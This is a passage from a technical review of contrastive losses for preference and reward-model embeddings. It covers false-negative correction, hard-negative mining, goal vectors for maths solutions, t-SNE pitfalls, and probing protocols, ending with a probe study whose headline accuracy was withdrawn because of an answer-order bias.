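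With 100 equally common classes and 255 negatives, the chance that at least one negative shares the anchor's class, and is therefore a false negative, is $1 - 0.99^{255}$, or about 92%. The average number of false negatives is 2.6. For preference data, these figures depend on what counts as a class. If each of 10,000 prompts is a class, the chance of a false negative falls to 2.5%. If the classes are good and bad answers in equal numbers, an anchor has about 128 false negatives on average. The same batch could therefore have almost no sampling bias for task identity but a great deal for quality.

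The correction starts from the fact that the overall distribution is a mixture, $p = \tau^+ p^+ + \tau^- p^-$, where $p^+$ is the distribution within the anchor's class. The average of $\phi$ over true negatives is therefore its average over all examples, minus the positives' share, divided by $\tau^-$. With $N$ random examples $u_i$ and $M$ positives $v_j$, the estimate is

$$g = \max\left\{ \frac{1}{\tau^-}\left( \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(u_i) - \tau^+ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \phi(v_j) \right),\; e^{-1/t} \right\}$$

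The first average covers the random examples, including false negatives. The second estimates how similar examples of the anchor's class are to the anchor, and multiplying it by $\tau^+$ gives the amount that false negatives contribute to the first average. Subtracting that amount and dividing by $\tau^-$ gives an average over true negatives. The floor $e^{-1/t}$ is the lowest value $\phi$ can take, since a cosine cannot fall below −1, and it keeps sampling noise from making the estimate negative. The debiased loss replaces the sum over negatives with $Ng$.

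As a check, suppose $\tau^+ = 0.1$ and $t = 0.5$, and the cosine is 0.8 with examples of the same class and 0 with all others. Then $\phi$ is 4.95 for the same class and 1 for the others, so its average over random examples is about 1.40. Subtracting $0.1 \times 4.95$ leaves 0.90, and dividing by 0.9 gives 1, the correct value for true negatives.

The correction improved a linear classifier's accuracy by 4.26 percentage points on the STL10 image dataset. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes, it raised accuracy from 73.6% to 74.6%.

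Preference data can break the correction in two ways. If quality is the target and a batch contains only chosen answers, there are no true negatives, so $\tau^-$ is zero and the formula divides by zero. The correction also fails if the positives don't represent the whole target class. Suppose half of all answers are good, and the only available positive is a second good answer to the same prompt, with a cosine of 0.9 to the anchor. Good answers to other prompts have a cosine of 0.1, and bad answers have a cosine of 0. The formula then subtracts $0.5 \times 6.05$ from an average of 1.11, and the floor replaces the negative result. Because the floor is a constant, the negatives no longer influence training. To debias for quality, the developer would need good answers to other prompts as positives.

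### Weighting, filtering and softening

A model learns more from some negatives than from others. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the debiased loss by giving more weight to negatives that the current embedding places close to the anchor. Before the correction for false negatives, a negative's weight is proportional to $\phi(y)^\beta$, where $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss favors these close negatives. Setting $\beta = 0$ recovers the debiased loss.

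The examples closest to the anchor are also the most likely to share its class. With the cosines from the check above, false negatives have 10% of the total weight at $\beta = 0$, 35% at $\beta = 1$ and 73% at $\beta = 2$. The correction has to remove more as $\beta$ grows, so errors in it do more damage. Robinson and colleagues treat the choice of $\beta$ as a compromise between a stronger training signal and this damage.

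The effect of the weighting on preference embeddings depends on the batch. A rejected answer to the anchor's own prompt is usually close to the anchor and is a correct negative for quality, so extra weight on it should help. If the batch has only one answer per prompt, the extra weight goes to answers on similar topics, whether good or bad.

Another approach is to drop suspected false negatives. *Discovering Global False Negatives On the Fly for Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Balmaseda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GloFND, which learns a similarity threshold for each anchor and excludes every negative whose similarity to the anchor is above it. The user chooses the fraction $\alpha$ of the dataset to exclude. After each batch, an anchor's threshold rises if more than that fraction of its negatives were above it, and falls if fewer were. The filter needs a reasonable embedding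 first, so in the ImageNet-100 experiments it started after 70 of 200 passes through the data.

Filtering raised the average accuracy of linear classifiers from 61.7% to 63.4%, although only 48.4% of the excluded pairs came from the same class. The share was 27.6% for an older method that picks the most similar examples within each batch. Balmaseda and colleagues note that the benefit depends on what counts as a false negative in the later task.

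When the target is quality, a filter that drops negatives too similar to the anchor could remove the wrong examples. If the anchor is the good maths answer in the separate-directions layout, a similarity threshold would exclude the bad maths answer, which is a correct negative, and keep the good medical answer, which is a false negative. The filter works when similarity already tracks the target, but it is disputed whether similarity tracks quality.

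Comparing only answers to the same prompt avoids part of this problem, because the topic no longer varies. *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes a way to build such preference pairs without human labels. A language model writes many responses to a prompt, an embedding model compares them with a reference answer, and a filter removes the most similar responses as possible positives. The rest serve as rejected answers. The filter relies on similarity to the reference as a sign of quality, so a good answer that takes a different approach would end up among the negatives. Where human preference labels exist, a developer can use them directly or generate negatives that match the positive's topic but not its quality.

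It is also possible to keep all the negatives and make the loss less certain about them. Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues (2025), in *I-Con*, describe InfoNCE as fitting one probability distribution to another. The target distribution $p(j \mid i)$ gives the positive for anchor $i$ a probability of 1 and every other example $j$ a probability of 0. They soften it to

$$\tilde{p}(j \mid i) = (1-\alpha)\, p(j \mid i) + \frac{\alpha}{N}$$

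where $N$ is the number of candidates and $\alpha$ now sets the amount of softening. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and 256 candidates, the positive's target probability is about 0.40 and every other candidate's is 0.0023. Chuang and colleagues keep the targets at 0 and 1 and change the fraction in the loss, which then no longer gives a proper probability distribution. In tests on sorting ImageNet pictures into 1,000 groups without labels, softening improved accuracy by 0.7 to 1.8 points for image encoders of three sizes.

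Softening the targets evenly reduces the penalty for pulling false negatives closer, but it does the same for true negatives. A good medical answer and a bad one get the same target probability, so the change adds no information about quality. Alshammari and colleagues also tried giving the extra probability to an example's nearest neighbours and to those neighbours' own neighbours. In an embedding that groups answers by topic, these would mostly be on the same topic as the example.

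### A controlled comparison

Experiments on these methods use different models and settings, so their gains are hard to compare. In *What Really Works for Universal Multi-Modal Embeddings?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested eight strategies on one model with the same training data. The benchmark, MMEB, has 36 datasets of images and text, and the score is the percentage of queries for which the model ranks the labelled candidate first. They first tuned ordinary settings such as the learning rate, which raised the baseline from 59.8 to 65.1.

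| Addition to the baseline | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.1 |
| More weight on similar negatives (two methods) | 63.9 and 64.8 |
| False-negative filtering with GloFND | 64.3 |
| Less weight on suspected false negatives | 65.0 |
| Harder batches (two methods) | 64.8 and 65.3 |
| Filtering, hard negatives and more weight on them | 65.1 |
| Filtering, hard negatives and harder batches (B3) | 69.0 |
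| B3 with more weight on similar negatives | 68.6 |

Neither treatment of false negatives beat the baseline when used alone. According to an AI judge that sorted each model's top-ranked candidates, GloFND raised the share of plausible but wrong ones from 17.2% to 18.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that the filter also removes hard negatives the model needs. False negatives affect the benchmark too, since the judge found that a quarter of the baseline's apparent errors were valid answers that the dataset had not labelled as correct.

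*Breaking the Batch Barrier (B3) of Contrastive Learning via Smart Batch Mining* (Thirukovalluru, Meng and colleagues, 2025) introduces B3, the one clear success. A previously trained model ranks all candidate answers for each query. For most kinds of task, B3 skips the top 30 or 70, which may be false negatives, and links the query to the next 100. It then groups strongly linked examples and builds batches from these groups, so that each example is compared with many difficult but probably true negatives.

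Li and colleagues credit the combination, but their ablations suggest that filtering contributes little. Without it, B3 still scored 68.4, keeping 3.3 points of its 3.9-point gain over the baseline. Replacing the harder batches with random ones lowered the score most, by 1.1 points. For preference embeddings, these results favour adding difficult same-task negatives over filtering random ones. The evidence is indirect, though, because the target in these datasets is a match between query and candidate, which similarity probably tracks much better than it tracks quality across subjects.

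### Similarities for four kinds of pair

A simple diagnostic can show whether an embedding encodes evaluation or only task identity. It groups pairs of answers by whether they share a task and whether they share a quality level, then plots a histogram of cosine similarities for each of the four groups. If equally good answers to the same question are embedded at the same point, the layouts from the maths and medical example give these values.

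| Layout | Same task, same quality | Same task, different quality | Different task, same quality | Different task, different quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped by question | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Grouped by quality | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Separate directions | 1 | 0.92 | −0.92 | −1 |
| Separate directions, medical answers swapped | 1 | 0.92 | −1 | −0.92 |

A gap between the two same-task columns indicates that quality affects distances within a task. If pairs from different tasks are more similar when their quality matches, some of that information is shared between tasks. The last row shows the reverse order because the direction from bad to good answers is opposite in the two subjects. Over many tasks with unrelated quality directions, the two different-task histograms would roughly coincide. The middle columns show whether task or quality dominates. Task dominates if a good and a bad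 answer to one question are more similar than two good answers to different questions, and quality dominates if they are less similar.

The comparison between tasks is closely related to the update formula of Razin and colleagues. Take a good and a bad answer to each of two prompts, $A$ and $B$, and use inner products instead of cosines. The average similarity of the two equal-quality pairs across the prompts, minus that of the two unequal-quality pairs, is

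$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big\langle h_{A^+} - h_{A^-},\; h_{B^+} - h_{B^-} \big\rangle$$

This is half the inner product that determines whether training on $A$ improves the ranking on $B$ in that formula. The part that both answers to a prompt share cancels here too, so matched sets of four answers can reveal a shared quality direction that large differences between tasks would obscure in a histogram.

Matching also guards against a problem that Li and colleagues found with histograms pooled over all queries. Ranking depends on the order of candidates for each query, which pooled histograms don't show. One strategy that gives more weight to similar negatives reduced the overlap between the histograms for correct candidates and hard negatives by 7.8 percentage points but lowered the benchmark score. B3 had almost the same overlap (58.6%, against 59.6% for that strategy) but scored 5.1 points higher.

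Preference pairs alone can't supply the quality labels for the diagnostic. A chosen answer was preferred only to the rejected answer in its own pair, and it may be worse than the rejected answer to another prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that a reward model's scores differ between prompts for reasons unrelated to quality, so those scores can't supply the labels either. The labels have to come from ratings on a common scale or from comparisons between answers to different prompts. Such comparisons may also help in training. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that they produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons did, across two datasets and six base models. A strong reward model replaced the human annotators in that experiment, so it doesn't show how reliably people can make these judgements.

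No published study seems to report all four histograms for a reward model, but several cover part of the comparison. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) measures the difference in neuron activations between the chosen and rejected answers to the same prompt. The root-mean-square difference was 0.002 to 0.008, and the paper concludes that mostly the same neurons process both answers. These figures cover only same-task pairs of different quality, so we can't judge whether they are small without the same measurement for answers to different prompts.

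*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) measures how far answers lie from the centres of groups such as helpfulness and harmlessness in a reward model trained on 400,000 preference examples. Examples near the harmlessness centre typically contained more harmful language, so that centre may represent the topic of harmful content rather than a judgement of how well the answer handled it.

Huang and colleagues made a comparison similar to the diagnostic, and the closest to it, between hidden states with the same preference label and those with different labels. Unlike the diagnostic, their comparison uses a chatbot's hidden states and does not separate pairs by task. They also found that the more similar two hidden states were, the closer together a reward model scored the two answers. Task identity could produce the same pattern, since answers to one prompt have much in common and reward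 models score different prompts at different levels.

Galatolo and Beloucif provide some evidence on pairs from different tasks, again using ordinary language models. One of their statistical tests compares the average similarity of answers with the same label to that of answers with different labels. Two answers drawn at random from a large dataset usually belong to different prompts, so the test mainly compares the two different-task columns. They found a significant difference in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. This suggests that chosen answers to different prompts have something in common, but it could be length or formatting. To rule that out, the pairs would have to match on length and formatting too.

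## Reward models trained with contrastive losses

Some researchers have added a contrastive loss to a reward model's Bradley-Terry loss, hoping to make good and bad answers easier to tell apart. Nath and colleagues provided an early example for language models.

### A goal vector for maths solutions

In their main experiment, Nath and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 257,584 pairs of solutions to 12,518 maths problems. Each pair had one solution with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer to the same problem. The problems came from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder collection. The loss adds a contrastive term $\mathcal{L}^C$ to the Bradley-Terry loss $\mathcal{L}^R$:

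$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^R + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}^C$$

A language model computes a vector called a hidden state at every token of a solution. For the contrastive term, the algorithm picks two random tokens from the correct solution. The hidden state at the earlier token, $h_i$, is the source state, and the one at the later token, $h_j$, is the positive goal state. The algorithm then picks another source state $h_m$ from the correct solution and a negative goal state $h_n$ from the incorrect one. Training minimises

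$$\mathcal{L}^C = -\ln \sigma\big(\cos(h_i, h_j)\big) - \ln\Big(1 - \sigma\big(\cos(h_m, h_n)\big)\Big)$$

which makes the states within a correct solution more similar to each other and less similar to those of the incorrect solution. The idea comes from reinforcement learning with goals, where the similarity between the current state and a goal can estimate how likely an agent is to reach it.

The trained model produces two scores. One is the usual reward from the scoring head. The other is the cosine similarity between the hidden state and a goal vector, which can be computed at every token. The goal vector is the average last-token hidden state of all preferred solutions in the training set.

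Adding the contrastive term made the usual reward better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Its AUROC rose from 0.805 to 0.852 on the GSM8K test problems and from 0.618 to 0.708 on the MATH test problems. On Helpful-Harmless, a dataset of conversations each with a chosen and a rejected reply, an 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way ranked 70.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% without the contrastive term.

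To test the goal vector, Nath and colleagues took 50 solutions to each test problem, discarded any solution whose cosine fell below zero at any token, and took a majority vote among the remaining answers. On MATH, the filter discarded 65.6% of the solutions, and the accuracy of the vote rose from 55.6% to 59.6%. On GSM8K, it discarded 35.9%, and accuracy rose from 84.8% to 86.0%.

### Recognising the solution or judging it

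All the hidden states in the contrastive term belong to the same problem, so the network can lower the loss by identifying the solution but not by identifying the problem. The two states in a positive pair come from the same text, and the network computes the later state from a passage that includes the earlier token.

Suppose an encoder gave every solution a direction at right angles to all the others, regardless of whether the solution was correct. The cosine would be 1 for positive pairs and 0 for negative pairs, giving a loss of 1.01. An encoder that doesn't separate the two kinds of pair has a loss of at least 1.39, and the lowest possible loss is 0.63. Recognising the solution therefore achieves half of the possible reduction. The other half requires a cosine of −1 between correct and incorrect solutions. Because the encoder processes one solution at a time, it can achieve this only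 by detecting a difference between correct and incorrect solutions.

Even an encoder with the lowest loss could use a different direction for each problem, with correct solutions at $v_x$ and incorrect ones at $-v_x$. The goal vector would then be the average of $v_x$ over the training problems. If these directions had nothing in common, the direction for a new problem would be almost at right angles to the average. The filter would discard correct and incorrect solutions about equally often, and the majority vote would not improve. It did improve, which suggests that correct solutions to different problems share something that incorrect ones lack. (This assumes that a problem still counted as wrong if the filter discarded all 50 solutions.)

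An appendix to the paper supports this reading. Goal vectors built from incorrect solutions worked worse as filters, which wouldn't happen if the vectors recorded only that a text was a maths solution. Using a random token from each preferred solution instead of the last one also lowered accuracy on MATH from 59.6% to 57.3%. In some examples, the cosine drops at the step where the solution goes wrong, such as multiplying a price per dozen by the number of doughnuts in a dozen. Task identity can't explain this, because the problem stays the same throughout. But these examples are hand-picked, and the paper also shows cases where the cosine is too noisy to locate the error.

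The shared component may still be narrower than evaluative content. Just as a linear head can combine separate quality directions for maths and medicine, the goal vector can average separate directions for different types of problem. If there were four equally common types, each with its own direction at right angles to the others, the goal vector's cosine would be 0.5 with correct solutions of every type and −0.5 with incorrect ones. A cut-off at zero would separate them perfectly and fail only on a fifth type. The filtering experiments can't rule this out because their test problems came from the same two collections as the training problems. A stronger test would be to build the goal vector without algebra problems, for example, and then use it to filter algebra solutions.

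The goal vector and the scoring head also don't provide independent evidence. On partial GSM8K solutions, the correlation between the two scores was at least 0.98 with a linear head. With a small neural network as the head, it was 0.87 to 0.92, and AUROC on MATH was slightly lower, at 0.693. Because the linear score and the cosine are so closely related, the Bradley-Terry loss may have produced much of the direction that makes the filter work. There is no control using a goal vector from the model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss alone. If that vector filtered equally well, the contrastive term would not be responsible for the shared component. There is also no probe for problem identity, so it is unclear how much of the vector still encodes the problem.

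### Comparisons within and between problems

The AUROC figures use one solution per problem, so they only compare solutions to different problems. A model can therefore get a high AUROC from task identity alone, without checking the solutions. Suppose a chatbot solves 90% of the easy problems and 10% of the hard ones in a set with equal numbers of both. A model that gives every solution to an easy problem a score of 1 and every solution to a hard problem a score of 0 has an AUROC of 0.90.

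Another experiment by Nath and colleagues avoids this weakness by ranking 50 solutions to the same problem. On MATH, the solution with the highest reward was correct 51.7% of the time with the contrastive term and 43.8% without it. A solution picked at random would be correct 40.2% of the time. On GSM8K, the figures were 84.6%, 80.8% and 74.9%. The contrastive term therefore improved the ranking of solutions within a problem, where knowing the problem's difficulty doesn't help.

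The researchers also varied how they chose the source and goal states. The last column shows the average AUROC across five other maths datasets.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | Five others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry only | 0.805 | 0.618 | 0.797 |
| Goal states from the same problem | 0.852 | 0.708 | 0.835 |
| Goal states from random solutions | 0.801 | 0.626 | 0.767 |
| Goal states averaged over the batch | 0.835 | 0.707 | 0.818 |
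| Source and goal from the last tenth | 0.829 | 0.643 | 0.828 |

When the goal states came from random solutions, which could belong to any problem, nearly all of the gain on MATH disappeared, and average performance on the other five collections was worse than with Bradley-Terry alone. This would be expected if the choice of negatives determines what a model learns. However, one passage in the paper describes only the negative goal states as randomly chosen, while another describes the positive ones as random too. If both were random, the variant also lost its positive signal, and the drop doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives.

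The last row is relevant to whether the model merely recognises the solution. When both states in a positive pair come from the last tenth of a text, they share almost all of the preceding passage, so recognition should be especially easy. The gain on MATH shrank from 0.090 to 0.025, but most of the gain on the five other collections remained.

Nath and colleagues tested one goal vector outside maths, made by averaging the vectors of 20 highly rated answers from HelpSteer. The reward model was trained on a different dataset, Helpful-Harmless, so the test also checked whether the vector works across datasets. They used the vector to choose between candidate continuations as a chatbot wrote, then compared its answers with those of a chatbot fine-tuned on the same 20 answers. GPT-4 judged the answers guided by the goal vector more helpful in 54.8% of cases and more complex in 60.8%. This is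 some evidence that the vector carries over, but the complexity result means the shared feature could be length or elaborate wording.

### Three other ways to choose negatives

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, added contrastive learning to a reward model because the features of chosen and rejected answers looked too similar. One of their methods, SimCSE, passes the same text through the network twice, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time. The two resulting vectors form the positive pair, and the other texts in the batch are the negatives. For a chosen answer, the negatives include its rejected partner and all the chosen answers to other prompts in the batch. Because the contrastive term doesn't use the preference labels, it pushes chosen answers away from each other as well as from rejected ones.

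They also applied the loss to differences between vectors. For each pair, the batch then contains $d$, the chosen answer's vector minus the rejected one's, and its reverse, $-d$. If $d'$ is the difference for another prompt and $c$ is the cosine between $d$ and $d'$, this other prompt adds

$$e^{c/\tau} + e^{-c/\tau}$$

to the denominator of the loss for $d$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. The sum is smallest when $c = 0$. The contrastive term therefore favours quality directions at right angles to each other, so that learning from one prompt would not help with another. The Bradley-Terry loss acts at the same time and may counteract this, but the contrastive term itself works against sharing.

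Wang and colleagues judged these reward models mainly by using them to train chatbots. Rewards were more stable during training, and GPT-4 rated the resulting chatbots slightly better. Applying SimCSE directly gave the best overall results. The section on contrastive learning reports no ranking accuracy for the reward models. Its only evidence about the vectors is a two-dimensional plot in which chosen and rejected answers overlap less after training with SimCSE.

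*CLARIFY*, the robot-training method of Mu and colleagues, has the opposite effect on quality directions. Its training data are pairs of short movements, and its quadrilateral loss takes two pairs at a time. Let $z^+$ and $z^-$ be the vectors of the preferred and rejected movements in one pair, and $w^+$ and $w^-$ those in the other. With $\ell$ for the distance between two vectors, the loss is the average of

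$$-\big[\ell(z^+, w^-) + \ell(w^+, z^-) - \ell(z^+, w^+) - \ell(z^-, w^-)\big]$$

Minimising it pulls the two preferred movements together, pulls the two rejected ones together, and pushes each preferred movement away from the other pair's rejected one. If the distances are squared, the squares of the individual vectors cancel and the expression becomes

$$-2\,\big\langle z^+ - z^-,\; w^+ - w^- \big\rangle$$

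In the formula of Razin and colleagues, this inner product also determines whether an update on one pair improves the ranking of another. Mu and colleagues train with plain distances, for which the identity isn't exact, but the loss still favours a common direction from worse to better.

But all the pairs come from a single robot task, so the common direction only has to work within that task. *CLARIFY* uses the distances between vectors to choose movements that a person could easily compare. On a task in which a robot arm turns a dial, a simulated judge could tell the movements apart in 76% of the chosen pairs, compared with 47% for the best alternative method. On a sweeping task, the final robot succeeded 40% of the time without either of *CLARIFY*'s contrastive losses, 62% with the quadrilateral loss, and 68% with an added loss that separates clearly different movements. These results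 support the claim that distances reflect performance within a task, but they don't measure how far apart different tasks would lie.

*CLIPO* (Cui, Cheng et al., 2026) applies a contrastive loss to a chatbot while it learns to solve problems with checkable answers. The chatbot writes 16 solutions to each prompt, and an added linear layer turns the average hidden state of each solution into an embedding. The contrastive loss, InfoNCE, uses one correct solution as the anchor, another as the positive, and the rest as negatives. A correct solution earns a higher reward if its embedding is more similar to the positive's than to the negatives'.

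Every negative belongs to the anchor's own task, but many may be false negatives for quality. If 12 of the 16 solutions are correct, 10 of the 14 besides the anchor and the positive are correct too. Cui and colleagues also tried a loss that adds up the similarities to all the correct solutions, so it doesn't penalise closeness to any of them. Removing the false negatives this way brought no visible benefit. The loss gained less than InfoNCE in the easier of their two experiments (0.5 points against 1.1) and the same in the harder one (1.35 points).

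With InfoNCE, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 63.3% on eight tests after training on GSM8K, and from 42.3% to 43.6% on six harder maths tests after training on MATH. When Cui and colleagues kept the added layer fixed, less than a third of each gain remained, so most of the improvement depended on learning the embedding. These results concern the chatbot's answers, but the paper shows the embedding itself in a two-dimensional plot, as *CLARIFY* and *Secrets of RLHF* do.

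### What t-SNE plots can and can't show

All three plots use t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours tend to stay together. It assigns every pair of points a probability of being neighbours, based on their distance relative to other distances, then searches for an arrangement on the plane that gives similar probabilities.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that a t-SNE plot can't show how strongly the original data are clustered. For any dataset with clusters and any chosen factor, there is another dataset whose clusters are weaker by that factor but for which t-SNE has exactly the same possible outputs. This is because adding a constant to every squared distance between points doesn't change the neighbour probabilities.

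In the separate-directions layout of the maths and medical answers, the good maths answer is 2 units from the bad maths answer and 10 units from the good medical answer. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance changes these distances to about 100.0 and 100.5. The ratio of the subject distance to the quality distance falls from 5 to almost 1, yet t-SNE can produce the same plot. You therefore can't tell from a plot whether task or quality dominates the distances. Adding the constant doesn't change which points are closer than others, so the theorem doesn't rule out a plot that shows the order of neighbours, but in practice t-SNE often distorts that order too.

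Bergam and colleagues also show that tiny changes in the distances can produce completely different plots. In one experiment, adding a single point at the centre of two high-dimensional clusters made the clusters disappear from the plot. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) gives further examples of well-separated clusters that t-SNE fails to show, even after tuning. Overlap in a plot therefore doesn't show that information is absent either.

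In *Secrets of RLHF*, chosen and rejected answers overlap before contrastive training. This is weak evidence that the reward model failed to encode the difference, because the separate-directions layout, which encodes quality perfectly, would show a similar overlap within each topic. Less overlap after training may mean that quality now has more influence on distances, but confirming this would require a measurement in the original space.

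The *CLARIFY* plots colour each movement by its return, the total reward it earned, and show a smooth transition from low to high. Each plot contains only one task, so clusters by task could not appear. The *CLIPO* plot includes several prompts. According to its caption, training produced "more distinct group clusters", with some separation between correct and incorrect solutions inside them. In *CLIPO*, a group is the set of solutions to one prompt, so the caption seems to describe mainly task clusters, with quality as a smaller difference within each. The paper's text instead emphasises the separation by correctness. InfoNCE within a prompt neither rewards nor penalises separation between prompts, so either reading is compatible with the loss.

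### Why ranking accuracy does not identify the embedding

A linear head can rank every pair correctly with several of the layouts described earlier. A gain in accuracy therefore shows that the head is using a more useful signal, but not which kind of embedding that signal comes from.

A recent reward model for image captions shows this especially clearly because its embedding never changes. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) train only a linear head on the hidden states of a frozen model that processes images and text, using no human preference labels. The chosen answer is a caption from the web, and the rejected one is usually an altered copy, such as "two brown horses beside a blue fence" where the fence in the original was red. The loss applies Bradley-Terry to every pairing of a chosen and a rejected caption in a batch of eight, so it compares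 captions from different images as well as captions for the same image.

Li and colleagues split the altered captions into two halves by whether CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could detect the change, and trained one head on each half. The two heads had similar accuracy on a general benchmark but differed by 6.4 percentage points at detecting hallucinations, which are claims about things that aren't in the image. Both heads took the same vectors as input, so the difference comes from the heads.

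Very high accuracy on the training comparisons is no more informative. In a grid of 540 training settings, every head correctly ranked at least 99.5% of pairs of the same kind as its training pairs. Choosing among these heads by their performance on a different kind of pair changed benchmark accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points.

The choice of rejected captions had a much larger effect. When all of them came from other images, the model ranked 99% of its training pairs correctly but did worse on the benchmark than the untrained model. Matching a caption to its image's topic was enough to solve the training task, just as reading the task code was enough in the example with $K$ tasks. In another test, the chosen captions came from people and the rejected ones from a model describing the same images. The resulting head scored 36% on the benchmark, where guessing would give 50%, and tended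 to pick captions with more hallucinations. Li and colleagues attribute this to differences in author, length and style.

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) found a related problem when scoring individual steps of a solution. Rewarding a step only for making the correct final answer more likely did a poor job of distinguishing good steps from bad ones. Contrasting the correct answer with plausible wrong ones raised AUROC to 0.765, slightly above the 0.759 of an established method based on Monte Carlo sampling. These figures again measure how well the scores separate good steps from bad ones, and the contrast acts on the scores rather than on distances between vectors.

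A better reward can have lower benchmark accuracy. Li and colleagues retrained their head on captions that a model had written itself, using automatic checks to find the errors. Choosing captions with this head reduced hallucinations by 5.1 points on a standard measure, but it did worse than the previous head on every reward benchmark. Accuracy may also understate what the network encodes about quality, because reward models usually score answers from the last layer. In the 4-billion-parameter model, a head that read an intermediate layer was 5.8 percentage points more accurate than one that read the last layer.

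## Probing for value and for task

Ranking accuracy measures an embedding and its scoring head together, whereas a probe tests the embedding alone. To separate evaluation from task identity, researchers need to train two probes on the same frozen vectors, one to predict the better answer in each pair and one to predict the task. They also need to train the first probe on some tasks and test it on others. For the maths and medical example, linear probes would give these accuracies.

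| Layout | Task probe | Quality probe | Quality probe trained on maths, tested on medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped by question | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Grouped by quality | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Separate directions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Separate directions, medical answers swapped | 100% | 50% | 0% |

In the last layout, a small neural network trained on both subjects could still rank every pair correctly by using the first entry to identify the subject and reversing its rule for medicine. Its perfect score would show that the embeddings encode quality, but not that the two subjects lack a shared direction for it.

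### A protocol and the errors it catches

| Step | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Train a task probe alongside the quality probe | Treating success on one as evidence that the other kind of information is missing |
| Train the same probe on random labels | Crediting the vectors with what the probe memorised |
| Keep everything from one pair on the same side of the split | Testing on near-copies of the training data |
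| Leave whole tasks out of training | Mistaking a separate rule for each task for a shared one |
| Score every pair in both orders | Counting a habit of picking the first answer as judgement |
| Compare with length and other simple rules | Mistaking a surface feature for quality |
| Count identical inputs | Blaming the model for text that the researchers cut off |

Pairs that share a prompt have to stay on the same side of the split. Even with these steps, accurate probes for task and quality don't show whether the two occupy separate parts of the vector, which disentanglement metrics are meant to measure.

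The identity of the prompt doesn't help a probe label preference pairs, but it can help it predict ratings, because some prompts get better answers than others. A probe for ratings therefore needs a further baseline that uses only the prompt.

The random labels come from control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) while studying probes for grammar. A probe that labels "walk" as a verb may have read its grammatical role from the vector, or it may have memorised that "walk" goes with "verb". *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the procedure as giving each word in the vocabulary a random label and then relabelling the whole text to match. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on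 the random ones. Hewitt and Liang found that, when labelling parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

A control for preference embeddings would use the prompt in place of the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls that would adapt well to this setting. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a written-out chain of reasoning will lead a model to the right answer when researchers patch it in. Success depends partly on the state's position in the chain, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC than the second control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and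 0.263 in the other, so they had picked up more than position.

With preference pairs, the first control would give all answers to a prompt the same random label, and the second would randomly swap chosen and rejected within each pair. If the probe was not trained on the test prompts, both controls should score about 50%. A score clearly above or below that means information has leaked from the training set into the test set.

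*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too artificial. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible model only memorises labels. Random labels for prompts have the same weakness. They measure how much a probe can memorise, and subtracting the accuracy on random labels from the accuracy on real ones doesn't give the amount of evaluative content. Reporting the two accuracies side by side is safer.

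### An accuracy that fell from 95.2% to 64.7%

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) shows how much these precautions matter. Its third version, from November 2026, withdraws the main results of the first.

Kirin studied Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The data came from HH-RLHF, the Helpful-Harmless dataset, in which the two texts of a pair share a conversation and differ only in the final reply. Kirin froze the model and averaged its hidden states over each text, then trained one linear probe on the difference between the chosen and rejected replies' vectors and another to label single replies as chosen or rejected. A larger evaluator, a neural network with 4.7 million parameters, took both replies and produced one score, with a positive score indicating a preference for the first.

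| Readout | Version 1 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 95.2% | 64.7% |
| Linear probe on differences | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| Linear probe on single replies | 21.75% | 54.9% |

The evaluator's original figure came from a test in which the preferred reply was always first. When Kirin repeated that test on all 8,552 pairs, accuracy was 94.9%. It was 19.2% when the preferred reply came second. In 75.8% of pairs, the evaluator chose the first reply in both orders.

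Let $s(c,r)$ be the score with the chosen reply first and $s(r,c)$ the score with it second. Kirin splits the score into a part that depends on content and a part that depends on order:

$$\text{content} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s(c,r) - s(r,c)\big], \qquad \text{order} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s(c,r) + s(r,c)\big]$$

Suppose the scores are 1.0 with the chosen reply first and 1.6 with it second. The first test counts the pair as correct because 1.0 is positive. But the content part is −0.3, which favours the rejected reply, and the order part of 1.3 outweighs it. The average order part in Kirin's evaluator was 1.26. The content part alone picked the preferred reply in 64.7% of pairs.

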